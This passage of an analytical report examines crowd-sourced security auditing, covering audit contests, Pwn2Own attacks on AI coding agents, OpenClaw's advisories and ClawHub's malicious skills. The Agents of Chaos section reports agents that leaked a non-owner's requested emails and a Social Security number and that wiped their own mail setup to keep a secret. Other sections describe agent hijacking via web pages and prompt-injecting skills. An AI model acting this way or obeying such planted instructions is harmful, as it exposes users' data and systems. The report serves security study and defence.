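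A contest can also take up the developers' time. The lead developer of a well-known project told Len that questions from Code4rena's auditors filled most of the working hours in the first two weeks. Code4rena later limited most entrants to one open question at a time, told them that projects didn't have to answer, and provided a bot that searched the documentation. Cantina's *Competitions* describes a similar limit, under which auditors with better reputations may contact the team more often. Tong suggests that auditors who have already reviewed the code privately should answer on the developers' behalf. These measures save time, but an entrant who can't get an answer may misunderstand the program and report a flaw that doesn't exist.

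Len still worried that a contest shows unreleased code to strangers, some of them anonymous. Immunefi's *Audit Competitions* argues that a launch will expose the code to every attacker anyway, and that during a contest the program holds no money to steal. This argument is good for code that will be public after launch, but much weaker for a company that intends to keep its code secret.

Len recommends spending at most half of the initial security budget on contest prizes and the rest on an audit firm, which would prepare the code before the contest and check the repairs afterwards. Tong also recommends combining contests with an audit firm, so they disagree mostly about the proportions.

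### The operators' own numbers

Immunefi supports its case with its 58 completed contests, which averaged 6.2 findings of high or critical severity, compared with an average of 1.5 in 1,178 published reports from three leading audit firms. The medians are much closer, at two and zero, because a few contests with very many findings, including one with 43, raise the contest average. The contests and the firms' audits also examined different programs. Tong, whose own company ran contests, warned that comparisons between individual audits are almost always flawed because the code, the severity scales and the amount of earlier checking differ.

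One of Immunefi's cases is closer to a fair test, because auditors had examined the code repeatedly since 2022. In May 2025, 151 people searched a version of FAssets, a program from the blockchain project Flare, and found nine high-severity flaws. A private review a month earlier had found none, but it focused on one component, so the nine flaws may have been elsewhere. Immunefi also presumably chose the example because it turned out well. The crowd submitted 633 reports, about 70 for each high-severity flaw, although some reports may have described less serious problems.

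Advertised counts of participants and findings can also mislead. Tong cites a platform that advertised 573 participants in a $1.2 million contest, of whom only 58 had submitted a valid finding. Some platforms count everyone who clicks a button to join. Another sales presentation listed 248 high-severity findings for a contest with a $60,000 pool. A pool of that size usually corresponds to about 3,000 lines of code, which would mean one high-severity finding about every 12 lines, so Tong suspects that the platform counted duplicates separately.

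### Losses that code audits don't prevent

Even if a contest found every flaw in the code, attackers would have other ways in. Stolen private keys, phishing and other deception accounted for about half of the money lost in major blockchain attacks between 2022 and early 2026. That share is sensitive to a few enormous thefts, since eight of more than two hundred incidents made up half of the total loss. These methods hardly appear in published audit findings. However, developers normally fix what auditors find, so the flaws in audit reports are bound to differ from the weaknesses that attackers later use, even when the audits work.

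In the largest theft, attackers took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* recounts. They broke into the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet software that Bybit used, and altered the wallet's interface so that it sent the money to them. KelpDAO later lost $292 million, although its contract code had no bug, because of a weakness in the configuration of a bridge, a system that moves assets between blockchains. An auditor who received only the contract code could not have found either problem.

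### A contest on released AI products

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers attack widely used products for prize money. Its Berlin event in May 2026 offered 13 AI products as targets, and contestants attacked ten of them. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives these results:

| Category | Products attacked | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Databases for AI systems | Chroma, Oracle Autonomous AI Database | One team broke into Chroma; the only attempt on Oracle's product failed |
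| Coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor | Five attempts on Codex, with one failure and one duplicate; four on Claude Code, with two duplicates; two on Cursor, both full wins |
| Programs for running or connecting to models | LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama | Two teams found flaws in LM Studio; one team found two in Ollama, one of them already known |
| Nvidia software | Megatron Bridge, Container Toolkit | Four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, the last with a duplicate; two of three attempts on Container Toolkit succeeded |

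Of the eleven attempts on coding agents, one failed and three relied on a flaw that someone had already found. Having so many duplicates among so few teams suggests that these flaws were fairly easy for people this skilled to find. Trend Micro traced the problems in all three agents to similar causes. Some ordinary developer tools have gained features that become dangerous when an agent can use them, and the agents ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge.

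Pwn2Own is less like a pre-release audit than Code4rena's contests are. The products it targeted were already in use, the organisers admitted only some of the record number of applicants, and more contestants than expected then withdrew. A team needs only one working attack to win, and those who attacked Megatron Bridge said they had found many, so the results don't show how many flaws a product has. A single failed attempt on Oracle's database is also weak evidence that it is secure.

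The event also showed why frozen code matters. Ollama's developers update the software so often that a contestant can spend weeks on an attack that doesn't work on the latest version.

### What carries over to AI tools

A team about to release an AI platform could copy much of Code4rena's procedure. It could freeze the code, run automated tools first and publish their findings, appoint a judge who has no stake in the result, merge reports that share a root cause, and have outsiders check the fixes. If the platform is open source, the contest exposes little that attackers couldn't already read.

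The prize money is much harder to copy. A pool of $60,000 for 3,000 lines of code is $20 a line, and at that rate 100,000 lines would cost $2 million. Contests have attracted auditors with awards that volunteers won't get. One person won more than $500,000 in a contest on the zkSync blockchain, according to Len. The prizes also encourage auditors to look for hard-to-find flaws, because a flaw that only one person finds pays hundreds of times as much as one that twenty people find. Volunteers who receive equal credit for every valid report have no such reason to spend two weeks on a hard flaw when they could report an easy one in an afternoon. But people who aren't competing for a prize have less reason to hide a promising lead from one another.

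AI developers are also under less pressure to find every flaw before launch. They can usually release a fixed version within days, whereas a smart contract's developers may be unable to fix a flaw after launch. AI teams may therefore be reluctant to delay a release to find a few more flaws, even though some users will keep running the flawed version.

The rules for what counts as a loss need the most rewriting. In a smart contract, a judge can often run the demonstration to see whether money moved to the wrong account, but an attack on an agent may work only some of the time because it depends on how the model responds. Code4rena's judges could also assume that administrators were trustworthy and that users checked each transaction before approving it, so they could dismiss or downgrade a report that relied on a careless user. In an agent platform, the model may act without asking, or ask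 the user to approve an action they have no good way to judge. The team therefore has to decide before the contest whether an attack counts if it succeeds in only one attempt out of ten, or if it succeeds only after the user clicks "approve".

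## What outside auditors found in the OpenClaw platform

Outsiders' search for flaws in OpenClaw is the best documented of any AI agent platform, but it took place after release. The project held no contest and offered no prizes. Many people were already using the program, and it kept changing while auditors examined it.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, date the program's first release, as Clawdbot, to 24 November 2025. It drew modest attention for two months. After it became OpenClaw on 29 January 2026, it gained about 60,000 GitHub stars in four days. The first published advisories date from 31 January, so the auditors arrived along with the users. Few auditors would probably have examined the program in November, when hardly anyone had heard of it.

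### Why auditors came without a bounty

OpenClaw stated in an early version of its security policy that it had no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, thinks the auditors came for the credit. He called every CVE identifier for a flaw in the program a "career trophy" in a spring 2026 blog post for OpenClaw.

In February, the company AISLE announced that its autonomous AI system had found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities disclosed so far, more than any other source. If so, at least five other people or groups found the remaining 58, since none of them found more than 14. Endor Labs, which sells security software, publicised six flaws it had found on 18 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*.

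Projects can easily give credit, but it also attracts people who haven't checked their claims. Under the same policy, reports without steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstrated impact and advice on repair would have to wait. The stated reason was the volume of AI-generated scanner findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their bug bounty in January after a similar flood of reports. Steinberger also complained that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws but not for repairing them.

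### The number of reports

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, GitHub recorded 1,309 advisories for OpenClaw. GitHub opens an advisory for each private report before anyone has checked it, so most of these were only unconfirmed reports. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 undecided.

That is about 12 reports a day for 111 days. If each took half an hour to check, the maintainers would have needed six hours a day before repairing anything. Steinberger wrote that the old routine of stopping everything to reproduce, fix and disclose a flaw was annoying when it happened five times a year but unworkable at fifteen times a day.

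The validity rate among decided cases was about 42 percent. Of the 109 reports rated critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95 as invalid, a validity rate of 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for all the others. Steinberger concluded that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. Part of the gap may come from how GitHub keeps records. If maintainers lower the rating of a valid critical report before publishing it, it no longer counts as critical, while an invalid report probably keeps the rating its author gave it.

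In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 issues with a security label in the project's public issue tracker and judged that 180 described a concrete security concern. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the problems, so their 50 percent is not a validity rate and can't be compared with the maintainers' 42 percent.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 602 OpenClaw advisories had been published by 15 May. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 629 in GitHub's central database on 23 September, more than for any other project. The difference of 27 doesn't show how many the project published over the summer, because the second count covers only advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. Advisories also surged well beyond OpenClaw. The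 database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories in 2026 up to 23 September, about three times as many as in any of the three previous full years.

### Where the flaws were

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the platform at fault. Messages reach OpenClaw through about fifteen adapters, one for each chat service, and each checks whether the sender is on the operator's list of permitted people. The gateway checks the identity of everything that connects to it and passes messages between the other parts. When the model decides to act, a dispatcher turns the decision into an operation such as opening a file or a web page. Commands for the host computer must also pass a command policy, which checks them against a list of permitted ones. Operators can confine the agent's tools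 to a sandbox.

| Part of the platform | Advisories in a February snapshot | Advisories to 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin loading and distribution | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the message channels account for just over half of the April total. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. The command policy was the largest group in February but only the third largest in April. Auditors may have found most of its easier flaws by then, or they may have turned to other parts of the code.

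Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. Most of the rest concern familiar kinds of software mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code for 446 of their 602 advisories, and the most common types were failures to check permissions (77), access to files outside the intended folder (31) and injected commands (30). An auditor of ordinary web software would know all three, so a team auditing an agent platform can recruit many people who don't specialize in AI security. About a third of the 446 were high severity or critical.

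### Many findings from one insight

A large share of these flaws came from a few mistaken assumptions that developers had repeated across the code. The clearest example concerns the lists of permitted senders. The chat service Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change, and OpenClaw accepted either as a match for an entry on the list. If an operator had permitted "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give orders to the agent.

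The Telegram adapter had a variant of the same flaw. When a Telegram user gives up a username, someone else can claim it, along with any access an OpenClaw operator had granted to that name. The project's automated tests had confirmed that granting access by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that a matching username no longer let messages through.

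Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause, across services that include Discord, Google Chat and iMessage. The developers had written each adapter separately, with no shared code for checking identity, so they could make the same mistake each time. A single shared function would have prevented all 13, and an auditor would have had to check it only once.

Another weakness was that the command policy evaluated commands by their text, which doesn't always show what they will do. Someone can split a command across two lines so that the policy and the computer interpret it differently. BusyBox combines many commands in one program, so permission to run it can amount to permission to run them all. Many common tools also accept shortened option names, which a rule against the full name will miss. Each trick produced a separate finding, although all of them exploit the policy's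 reliance on text.

An auditor who understands an assumption the developers made can look for every place where they relied on it. One insight can make many related flaws easier to find, as it did with the processors that protect bank PINs. In an open-source project, other auditors can also learn what to look for from each published fix. That may help explain why 150 advisories appeared in the last twelve days of February, although AI tools and the project's sudden fame are also plausible causes.

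Families of related flaws also make totals harder to interpret. The CVE Program's rules favour counting the 13 identity flaws separately, but a contest judge might merge them into one. For a team about to release, the first such report is useful for far more than one repair, because the developers then know to check all the other adapters themselves rather than wait for volunteers to report each flaw.

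### The written trust model

The maintainers published a trust model so they could close mistaken reports without arguing each case from the beginning. Under this model, each gateway should serve one operator, or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares its power to use tools, and anyone who can change the configuration files counts as a trusted operator.

Many alarming discoveries are not vulnerabilities. If one member of a team can read another member's conversations through the shared gateway, the software is working as intended. A conversation's identifier tells the gateway where to send a message, so a report that treats it as a password is mistaken. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include the complaint that somebody who already holds the access token can do damage with it. The display-name flaw did count as a vulnerability, because it let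 a stranger pass a check meant to keep strangers out.

OpenClaw's rules changed while people were auditing it. An early policy excluded only exposure to the public internet, use against the project's advice, and prompt injection. A later version also excluded disputes between hostile users of one gateway and attacks that first require the ability to change trusted local files, but it no longer excluded every report of prompt injection. In May 2026, the documentation still described a personal assistant with a single trusted operator. By July, OpenClaw also supported group chats and teams whose members trusted one another. The overall validity rate of 42 percent therefore covers a period in which the definition of "valid" was still changing.

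A written trust model saves work for auditors and maintainers, since an auditor can read it before spending a week on something the maintainers will dismiss. But the maintainers also have to repair whatever falls inside the boundary they set, which gives them a reason to draw it narrowly. Users may also ignore the trust model. The project's policy excludes exposure to the public internet, but that exposure still puts users at risk. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard reported tens of thousands of misconfigured OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach.

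A count of confirmed flaws gives a flaw in a rare configuration the same weight as a flaw in one that nearly everybody uses. Steinberger wrote that most of the hardening addressed multi-user threats that most people never face, and that some of it removed features for people running OpenClaw on one machine at home.

### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

The sharpest public disagreement about OpenClaw's boundaries followed *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of how its agents behave. The team set up six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. They identified at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail.

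A researcher who did not own the agent invented an urgent problem and asked it for a list of recent emails. The agent supplied 124 records and then the text of nine messages unrelated to the researcher. The same agent agreed to keep a different researcher's secret. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own local mail setup instead, but the email remained on the provider's server. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole message.

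The study also reported failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. The researchers wanted to show that serious failures were possible, which requires only one example, and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur.

Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad command-line access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that people who share an agent with others they don't trust are also sharing its tools. On this view, the study had found no hidden flaw in how the program checks identity.

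In the first version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues disclosed that the agents had no limits on their tools and unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. They didn't mention that this differed from the default settings. In the revised version they do, and they add that the setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They describe the result as a "homebrewed" system for multiple agents and users. Steinberger was therefore right that the original framing left out something important, and the researchers accepted the point.

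The lack of a sandbox is a weaker objection. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy, sandboxing is off by default, so the researchers' agents resembled an ordinary installation in this respect. The researchers also ran each agent on its own virtual machine, which protected their computers better than a normal installation would have. A sandbox limits what commands can access, so it would not by itself stop an agent from revealing an email to someone allowed to talk to it.

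The remaining disagreement is about how people will use the program. If they keep to one trusted person per agent, most of the eleven cases can't arise. But owners may well connect an agent to a group chat without checking everyone in it, and such use has become more likely since OpenClaw 2.0 was released at the end of August. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), that version added shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, and a new sandbox that is off by default. The trust model still requires those people to trust one another.

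The same two weeks of work could thus count as ten breaches or almost none. The organisers of an AI platform audit can avoid much of this argument by giving every auditor the same configuration and deciding beforehand which kinds of user the platform is meant to withstand.

### What an earlier audit could have caught

Volunteers could have found some of the flaws before release. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes the best candidate, which attackers could exploit if a user simply visited a malicious web page. A script on the page connected to the gateway on the user's computer and guessed passwords as fast as it could, because the gateway didn't limit attempts from the same machine. Once the script had the right password, it registered itself as a trusted device, which the gateway approved without asking the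 user. The attacker then controlled the agent.

Oasis Security, which found the flaw, stressed that it did not depend on plugins or unusual settings. Anyone with a fresh copy of the program could have discovered it, and the developers fixed it within a day. A pre-release audit might therefore have led to an easy fix, if someone had thought to attack the gateway from a web page.

The identity flaws were also visible in the code, and even in the tests. A crowd might have found them, but so might one experienced person who compared the adapters and asked what each service lets its users change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that, before release, a shared set of tests would have exposed at least three flaws in how adapters checked that incoming messages came from the service. One of these, in the connection to the telephone service Twilio, was a documented option that the developers had described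 only as "less secure". Endor Labs listed it among its six finds.

Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used automated scanners on the faulty code behind 217 advisories. Together, the scanners caught only 68 of the 217, or 31 percent. This was by a lenient standard, which counted any alarm in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the alarm concerned something else.

The researchers then wrote rules specifically for OpenClaw, which raised the success rate to 67 percent for one scanner and 75 percent for the other. They based these rules on 229 earlier advisories, so a team preparing its first release could not have written them. When the researchers checked a sample of 50 alarms that the rules raised on the current code, only six were real, so a maintainer would have to inspect about eight alarms to find each real problem.

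Even the special rules caught at most half of one type of flaw, in which the developers list what is forbidden and leave something out. A scanner can detect that a list exists, but somebody has to think of what is missing, and a varied crowd should be good at that.

Other flaws would probably have escaped an early audit. Some depend on settings that a volunteer with a clean installation wouldn't try, and others were in code the developers wrote later. The two studies of advisories classify flaws by type and location, not by when they entered the program, so they can't show what share already existed in November 2025 or in late January.

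### Why the number of reports fell

Steinberger wrote in the spring that incoming reports had dropped significantly over the previous few months, and attributed this to the hardening of the whole system. His post gives no monthly figures, but the published advisories allow a rough check. The first three rows below come from Suwansathit and colleagues. The last two are approximate because they are differences between their total and the later totals from OpenClaw and from Zhang and colleagues.

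| Period in 2026 | New published advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 |
| 1 to 15 May | 67 | 4.5 |

Publication of advisories fell sharply after February but then held steady at more than four a day until at least mid-May. Only 28 cases were undecided at the end of April, so at least 39 of the 67 advisories published in early May must have come from newer reports rather than a backlog. If the total number of reports was still falling then, the decline was probably mostly in invalid reports.

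Repairs are one likely cause of the overall decline. The maintainers had fixed hundreds of flaws, replaced some loose checks with strict lists and started scanning new code before accepting it. They had also moved functions from the core into plugins, which reduces flaws in the platform but may only shift some of them elsewhere.

Stricter rules could produce the same decline without making the program any safer. An auditor who reads a long list of exclusions may not send a report they would have sent a month earlier. Auditors may also have lost interest, because the first few CVE identifiers for the most talked-about program of the year did more for their reputations than the five-hundredth. Bug bounties show a similar drop in reports after the initial burst. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent searching, so the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

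People who later searched with a fresh approach kept finding flaws, and their results are more informative. In July, The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) reported on three high-severity flaws that the researcher Chinmohan Nayak had discovered. Nayak said an attacker could use them to run code on the host computer by sending a WhatsApp message. The maintainers had written in their advisories that the practical impact depended on how the operator had configured the program and whether less trusted input could reach the flaw.

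Two of the three flaws involved incomplete lists of forbidden inputs. The third was a similar oversight. OpenClaw blocked the sandbox from opening the folders where users keep their passwords and keys, but let it open the larger folder that contains them. Auditors had been reporting incomplete lists since the winter and were still finding more months later.

The security firm Trail of Bits then examined the platform as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Its experts searched for vulnerabilities with AI tools and reviewed the results themselves. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. Several involved permissions that were lost when an agent passed a request through multiple steps, or long-running tasks that continued after the operator had withdrawn access.

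These flaws seem harder to notice than a missing password limit, and none was critical. This would make sense if most of the easiest and worst flaws were already gone. But Trail of Bits also had different skills from the people who searched in February, and the code had changed a lot since then, so some of the 24 flaws may have been new.

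## Finding flaws across many plugins

A crowd large enough to audit OpenClaw may be too small to audit its plugins, because they are thousands of small programs by different authors rather than one program that everyone studies. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, in March 2026. A skill normally contains a file of instructions for the agent, and 44 percent of the skills also contained program code.

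If 100 volunteers each spend ten hours auditing a marketplace of 2,000 plugins, they have half an hour per plugin. If installing a plugin and understanding its purpose takes 20 minutes, preparation takes two-thirds of their time and leaves ten minutes per plugin for the search. If they chose 200 plugins instead, each would get five hours, and preparation would take only 67 of the 1,000 total hours, as long as one person handled each plugin. In March, ClawHub had so many skills that the same volunteers would have had 74 seconds for each. Spreading volunteers this thinly also leaves no second auditor to catch what the first one misses.

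Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority. A mistake in a plugin that looks up train times could therefore expose the user's email. OpenClaw's *Security* page for ClawHub directs reports of such mistakes to the plugin's publisher, who may not act on them. Li and colleagues checked 1,279 skills that relied on outside software components with known vulnerabilities. Six months later, 89 percent of the vulnerabilities were still there, and authors had upgraded or removed the component in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Many of these authors were still active, since 55 percent of the skills had a new version by then. Among all skills, 43 percent had a new version, so a review of one version soon becomes outdated.

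### Examining one plugin

An auditor starts by listing what a plugin can reach, such as files, passwords, commands and outside services, and who can trigger each of its functions. *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), a guest post on the blog of the security company Sucuri, describes how one researcher examined dozens of WordPress plugins. The researcher used each site as different types of users, from anonymous visitors upwards, and noted what each type could do.

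Next, the auditor traces untrusted input, which is any text an outsider can influence, until it reaches an operation with consequences, such as a database query or a command. In an agent plugin, this text might be a city name that the model copied from an email. If there is no effective check before the text reaches the operation, the plugin probably has a flaw. Sucuri's guest author found functions whose names suggested they cleaned the input, but they returned it unchanged.

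Permissions need a separate check, because harmless input can still come from someone who has no right to make the request. One common mistake was checking that a user could read courses in general without checking that the particular record belonged to that user.

An auditor who has found a mistake in one plugin can look for it in others. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this search for MCP servers, which give agents tools through a common standard and count as plugins here. The software looked for three known types of mistake in 39,884 public code repositories, then used a test agent to check whether someone could trigger each suspected flaw. It confirmed 106 new flaws, about one per 376 repositories. The team excluded tools whose stated purpose is to run any command, since that behavior is intended.

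Finally, the auditor confirms the flaw in an isolated copy that holds only fake data. Sucuri's guest author kept two nearly identical websites and installed the plugin on only one, so that any difference in behaviour came from the plugin. The author restored the site to a saved state before testing each new plugin. One database flaw that looked serious in the code turned out not to be exploitable, because WordPress adds backslashes to incoming text and the plugin's developer had forgotten to remove them.

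A volunteer with half an hour will often have to skip this last step, which leaves the maintainers to discover which reports are wrong.

### Malicious plugins on ClawHub

The best-known audit of ClawHub looked for malicious plugins rather than mistakes. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company, searched all 2,857 skills then available with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Of the 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They were disguised as useful tools, such as video summarisers, and included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords and other data. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

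Other audits of skills produced very different figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) studied two other marketplaces in December 2025, and *Context Matters* (2026) quotes its result and that of a smaller audit. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the automated verdicts that ClawHub had reached by the end of May.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
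|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious skills | At most 7.7% |
| Smaller audit quoted in *Context Matters* | 3,984 | Critical problems, such as malware or prompt injection | 13.4% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Vulnerabilities, including prompt injection and data theft | 26.1% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
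| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 | Honest mistakes in code, confirmed by hand | 0.6% |

Most of the spread comes from what each audit counted. "Suspicious" on ClawHub means that a user should look more closely, perhaps because the skill has broad powers or a poor description of them. Koc and colleagues also compared three scanners' results on the same skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82 percent were flagged by only one. The scanners check for different things, so a marketplace that relied on one would miss much of what the others flag.

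Automatic flags also create work for moderators. OpenClaw reported in the spring that the ClawHub team had closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month. About 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were appeals by authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. This share isn't the flags' error rate, because authors with truly suspicious skills have less reason to appeal and some wrongly flagged authors may not bother.

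Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors of malicious skills. The best detector overall missed 7.0 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If a marketplace had 206 malicious skills among 67,453, the counts in ClawHub's verdicts, a detector with these error rates would catch about 192 of them and raise about 4,200 false alarms, or 22 for every malicious skill caught. The real ratio could differ because the test skills weren't a random sample of ClawHub.

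Many false alarms concerned ordinary access to passwords or settings. For example, a plugin for making phone calls set off an alarm by sending its access key to the company that issued it.

### Why these counts don't measure the search for mistakes

The number of malicious plugins depends heavily on how often attackers upload copies. The 335 ClawHavoc skills used nearly identical tactics, so whoever recognised one could find the others with little further insight. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces, which left only 193. They reviewed these and 157 skills from another collection by hand, and could confirm malicious intent in 243 of the 350.

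Hidden commands and connections to unrelated servers suggest malice, whereas an honest mistake can look like ordinary code until someone traces where its input comes from. In the data from Koc and colleagues, the malware scanner VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills judged malicious but 13 percent of those judged suspicious. SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and powers, flagged 7 percent of the malicious skills and 75 percent of the suspicious ones. An auditor could likewise be excellent at detecting malice but poor at finding mistakes, or the reverse.

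*Scan Before You Install* (2026) found no evidence of bad intent in the skills whose vulnerabilities it confirmed. One skill had the agent treat the text of a bug report or feature request as its specification and work without asking for approval. This was a sensible way to automate programming, but it was unsafe because an attacker could write the request.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on honest mistakes, because they set malware aside. Their software searched for places where text from the agent could be run as a command or program code. It flagged 848 of the 48,682 skills, and a human reviewer confirmed 315 of these (37 percent). Thirteen of the 315 showed a possible sign of malice, but closer inspection found none to be malicious.

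The true number is higher than 315, which includes only flaws of two kinds that this method could find. The software had skipped two types of JavaScript file, and checking them added 32 flawed skills. It also didn't cover the shell scripts that 14 percent of skills contain.

### What WordPress plugins add

WordPress offers a longer history of outsiders searching other people's plugins, though again after release. Wordfence, a security company, pays for reports about WordPress plugins and themes. It sorts each report into one of four groups:

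| Month | Reports | In scope | Out of scope | Rejected | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (Wordfence) | 325 | 138 | 122 | 47 | 18 |
| December 2025 (Wordfence) | 759 | 149 | 329 | 198 | 83 |
| February 2026 (Wordfence) | 1,078 | 257 | 403 | 294 | 124 |
| March 2026 (Wordfence) | 1,718 | 318 | 306 | 748 | 346 |
| April 2026 (Wordfence) | 1,288 | 180 | 165 | 572 | 371 |

The share of reports that were valid and in scope fell from 42 percent in July to 20 percent in December and 14 percent in April. These figures understate the validity rate, because an out-of-scope report may describe a real flaw in a plugin that the program doesn't cover, and many duplicates are probably correct. But the share of rejected reports rose from 14 percent in July to 44 percent in April, so the quality of reports probably declined.

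The number of active researchers rose from 122 in December to 327 in April, but in-scope reports rose only from 149 to 180. This resembles the diminishing returns of a discovery curve, but the monthly results vary too much to establish a trend. In March, nearly as many researchers as in April submitted 318 in-scope reports. The researchers could also choose among many plugins, unlike auditors of a single program.

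The program's rules influence where people look. Wordfence accepts reports of the most dangerous flaws only if the plugin has at least 25 active installations, and of some other serious types only if it has at least 500. An older copy of the rules excluded plugins with fewer than 1,000 installations if they had gone two years without an update. Few reports about small plugins would therefore qualify, even if those plugins had many flaws. In April, only five in-scope reports concerned plugins listed with fewer than 1,000 installations.

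Sucuri's guest author sought out plugins that others hadn't examined, choosing them partly by how long they had gone without an update. A plugin with 600 installations and no update for two years could be a better target than one with 200,000 installations and an update last week. By August 2026, the author had confirmed sixteen vulnerabilities, most of them previously unreported. The author used an AI model for much of the first reading, then manually tested the possible flaws it flagged.

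One person's success with dozens of plugins suggests that neglected plugins still contain flaws that moderate effort can reveal. It doesn't show how common such flaws are, because the author picked plugins that seemed likely to have them and didn't say exactly how many plugins were reviewed.

### Are they the same few mistakes?

In December, 60 of Wordfence's 149 in-scope reports concerned cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Another 28 concerned plugins that allowed actions without checking permission. These two types made up 59 percent of the total. In April they made up 42 percent, and adding privilege mistakes, database injection and access to forbidden folders brought the share to 59 percent.

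On ClawHub, about nine in ten of the 315 flaws let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The share is this high partly because the software searched only for flaws that let an attacker run commands or program code. Bounty programs that pay only for listed types of flaw have a similar effect. A type of flaw may be missing from the records because it is rare or because nobody searched for it.

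Experienced developers make these mistakes too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two in Anthropic's official plugin for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. One let an attacker alter the commands the plugin ran. The other, an incomplete check, let requests reach outside the permitted folder.

Copying can make one mistake look like many. Li and colleagues examined 1,350 entries in which a Python skill specified an exact version of an outdated component with known vulnerabilities. Of these, 1,092 came from one 127-line list that a single author had copied into 40 skills. A scanner that reports each entry separately could appear to have made more than a thousand discoveries.

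Most vulnerable components also posed little practical danger. Of the 1,555 skills with such a component, only 47, or 3 percent, let input from the agent reach the faulty part. By contrast, the team successfully exploited 21 of the 22 mistakes it tested in the skills' own code in a sandbox. A crowd running a standard component scanner would therefore quickly produce a long list but miss most of the flaws that matter.

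Duplicate reports are better evidence that a flaw was easy to find than the fact that many flaws are of the same type. Wordfence received 13 duplicates for every 100 in-scope reports in July 2025 and 206 in April 2026. In *The Future of The Patchstack Bug Bounty Program*, Jong (2026) writes that some flaws drew more than 20 reports each at Patchstack, which runs another bounty for WordPress plugins. Jong attributes this to AI tools that quickly recognise certain patterns.

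Even a familiar type of flaw can be hard to judge. Two experts independently classified all 848 flagged ClawHub skills and agreed only moderately. They differed mainly over whether some settings came from the agent, which an attacker might influence, or from the operator, whom the plugin can trust. A written trust model could settle many such cases.

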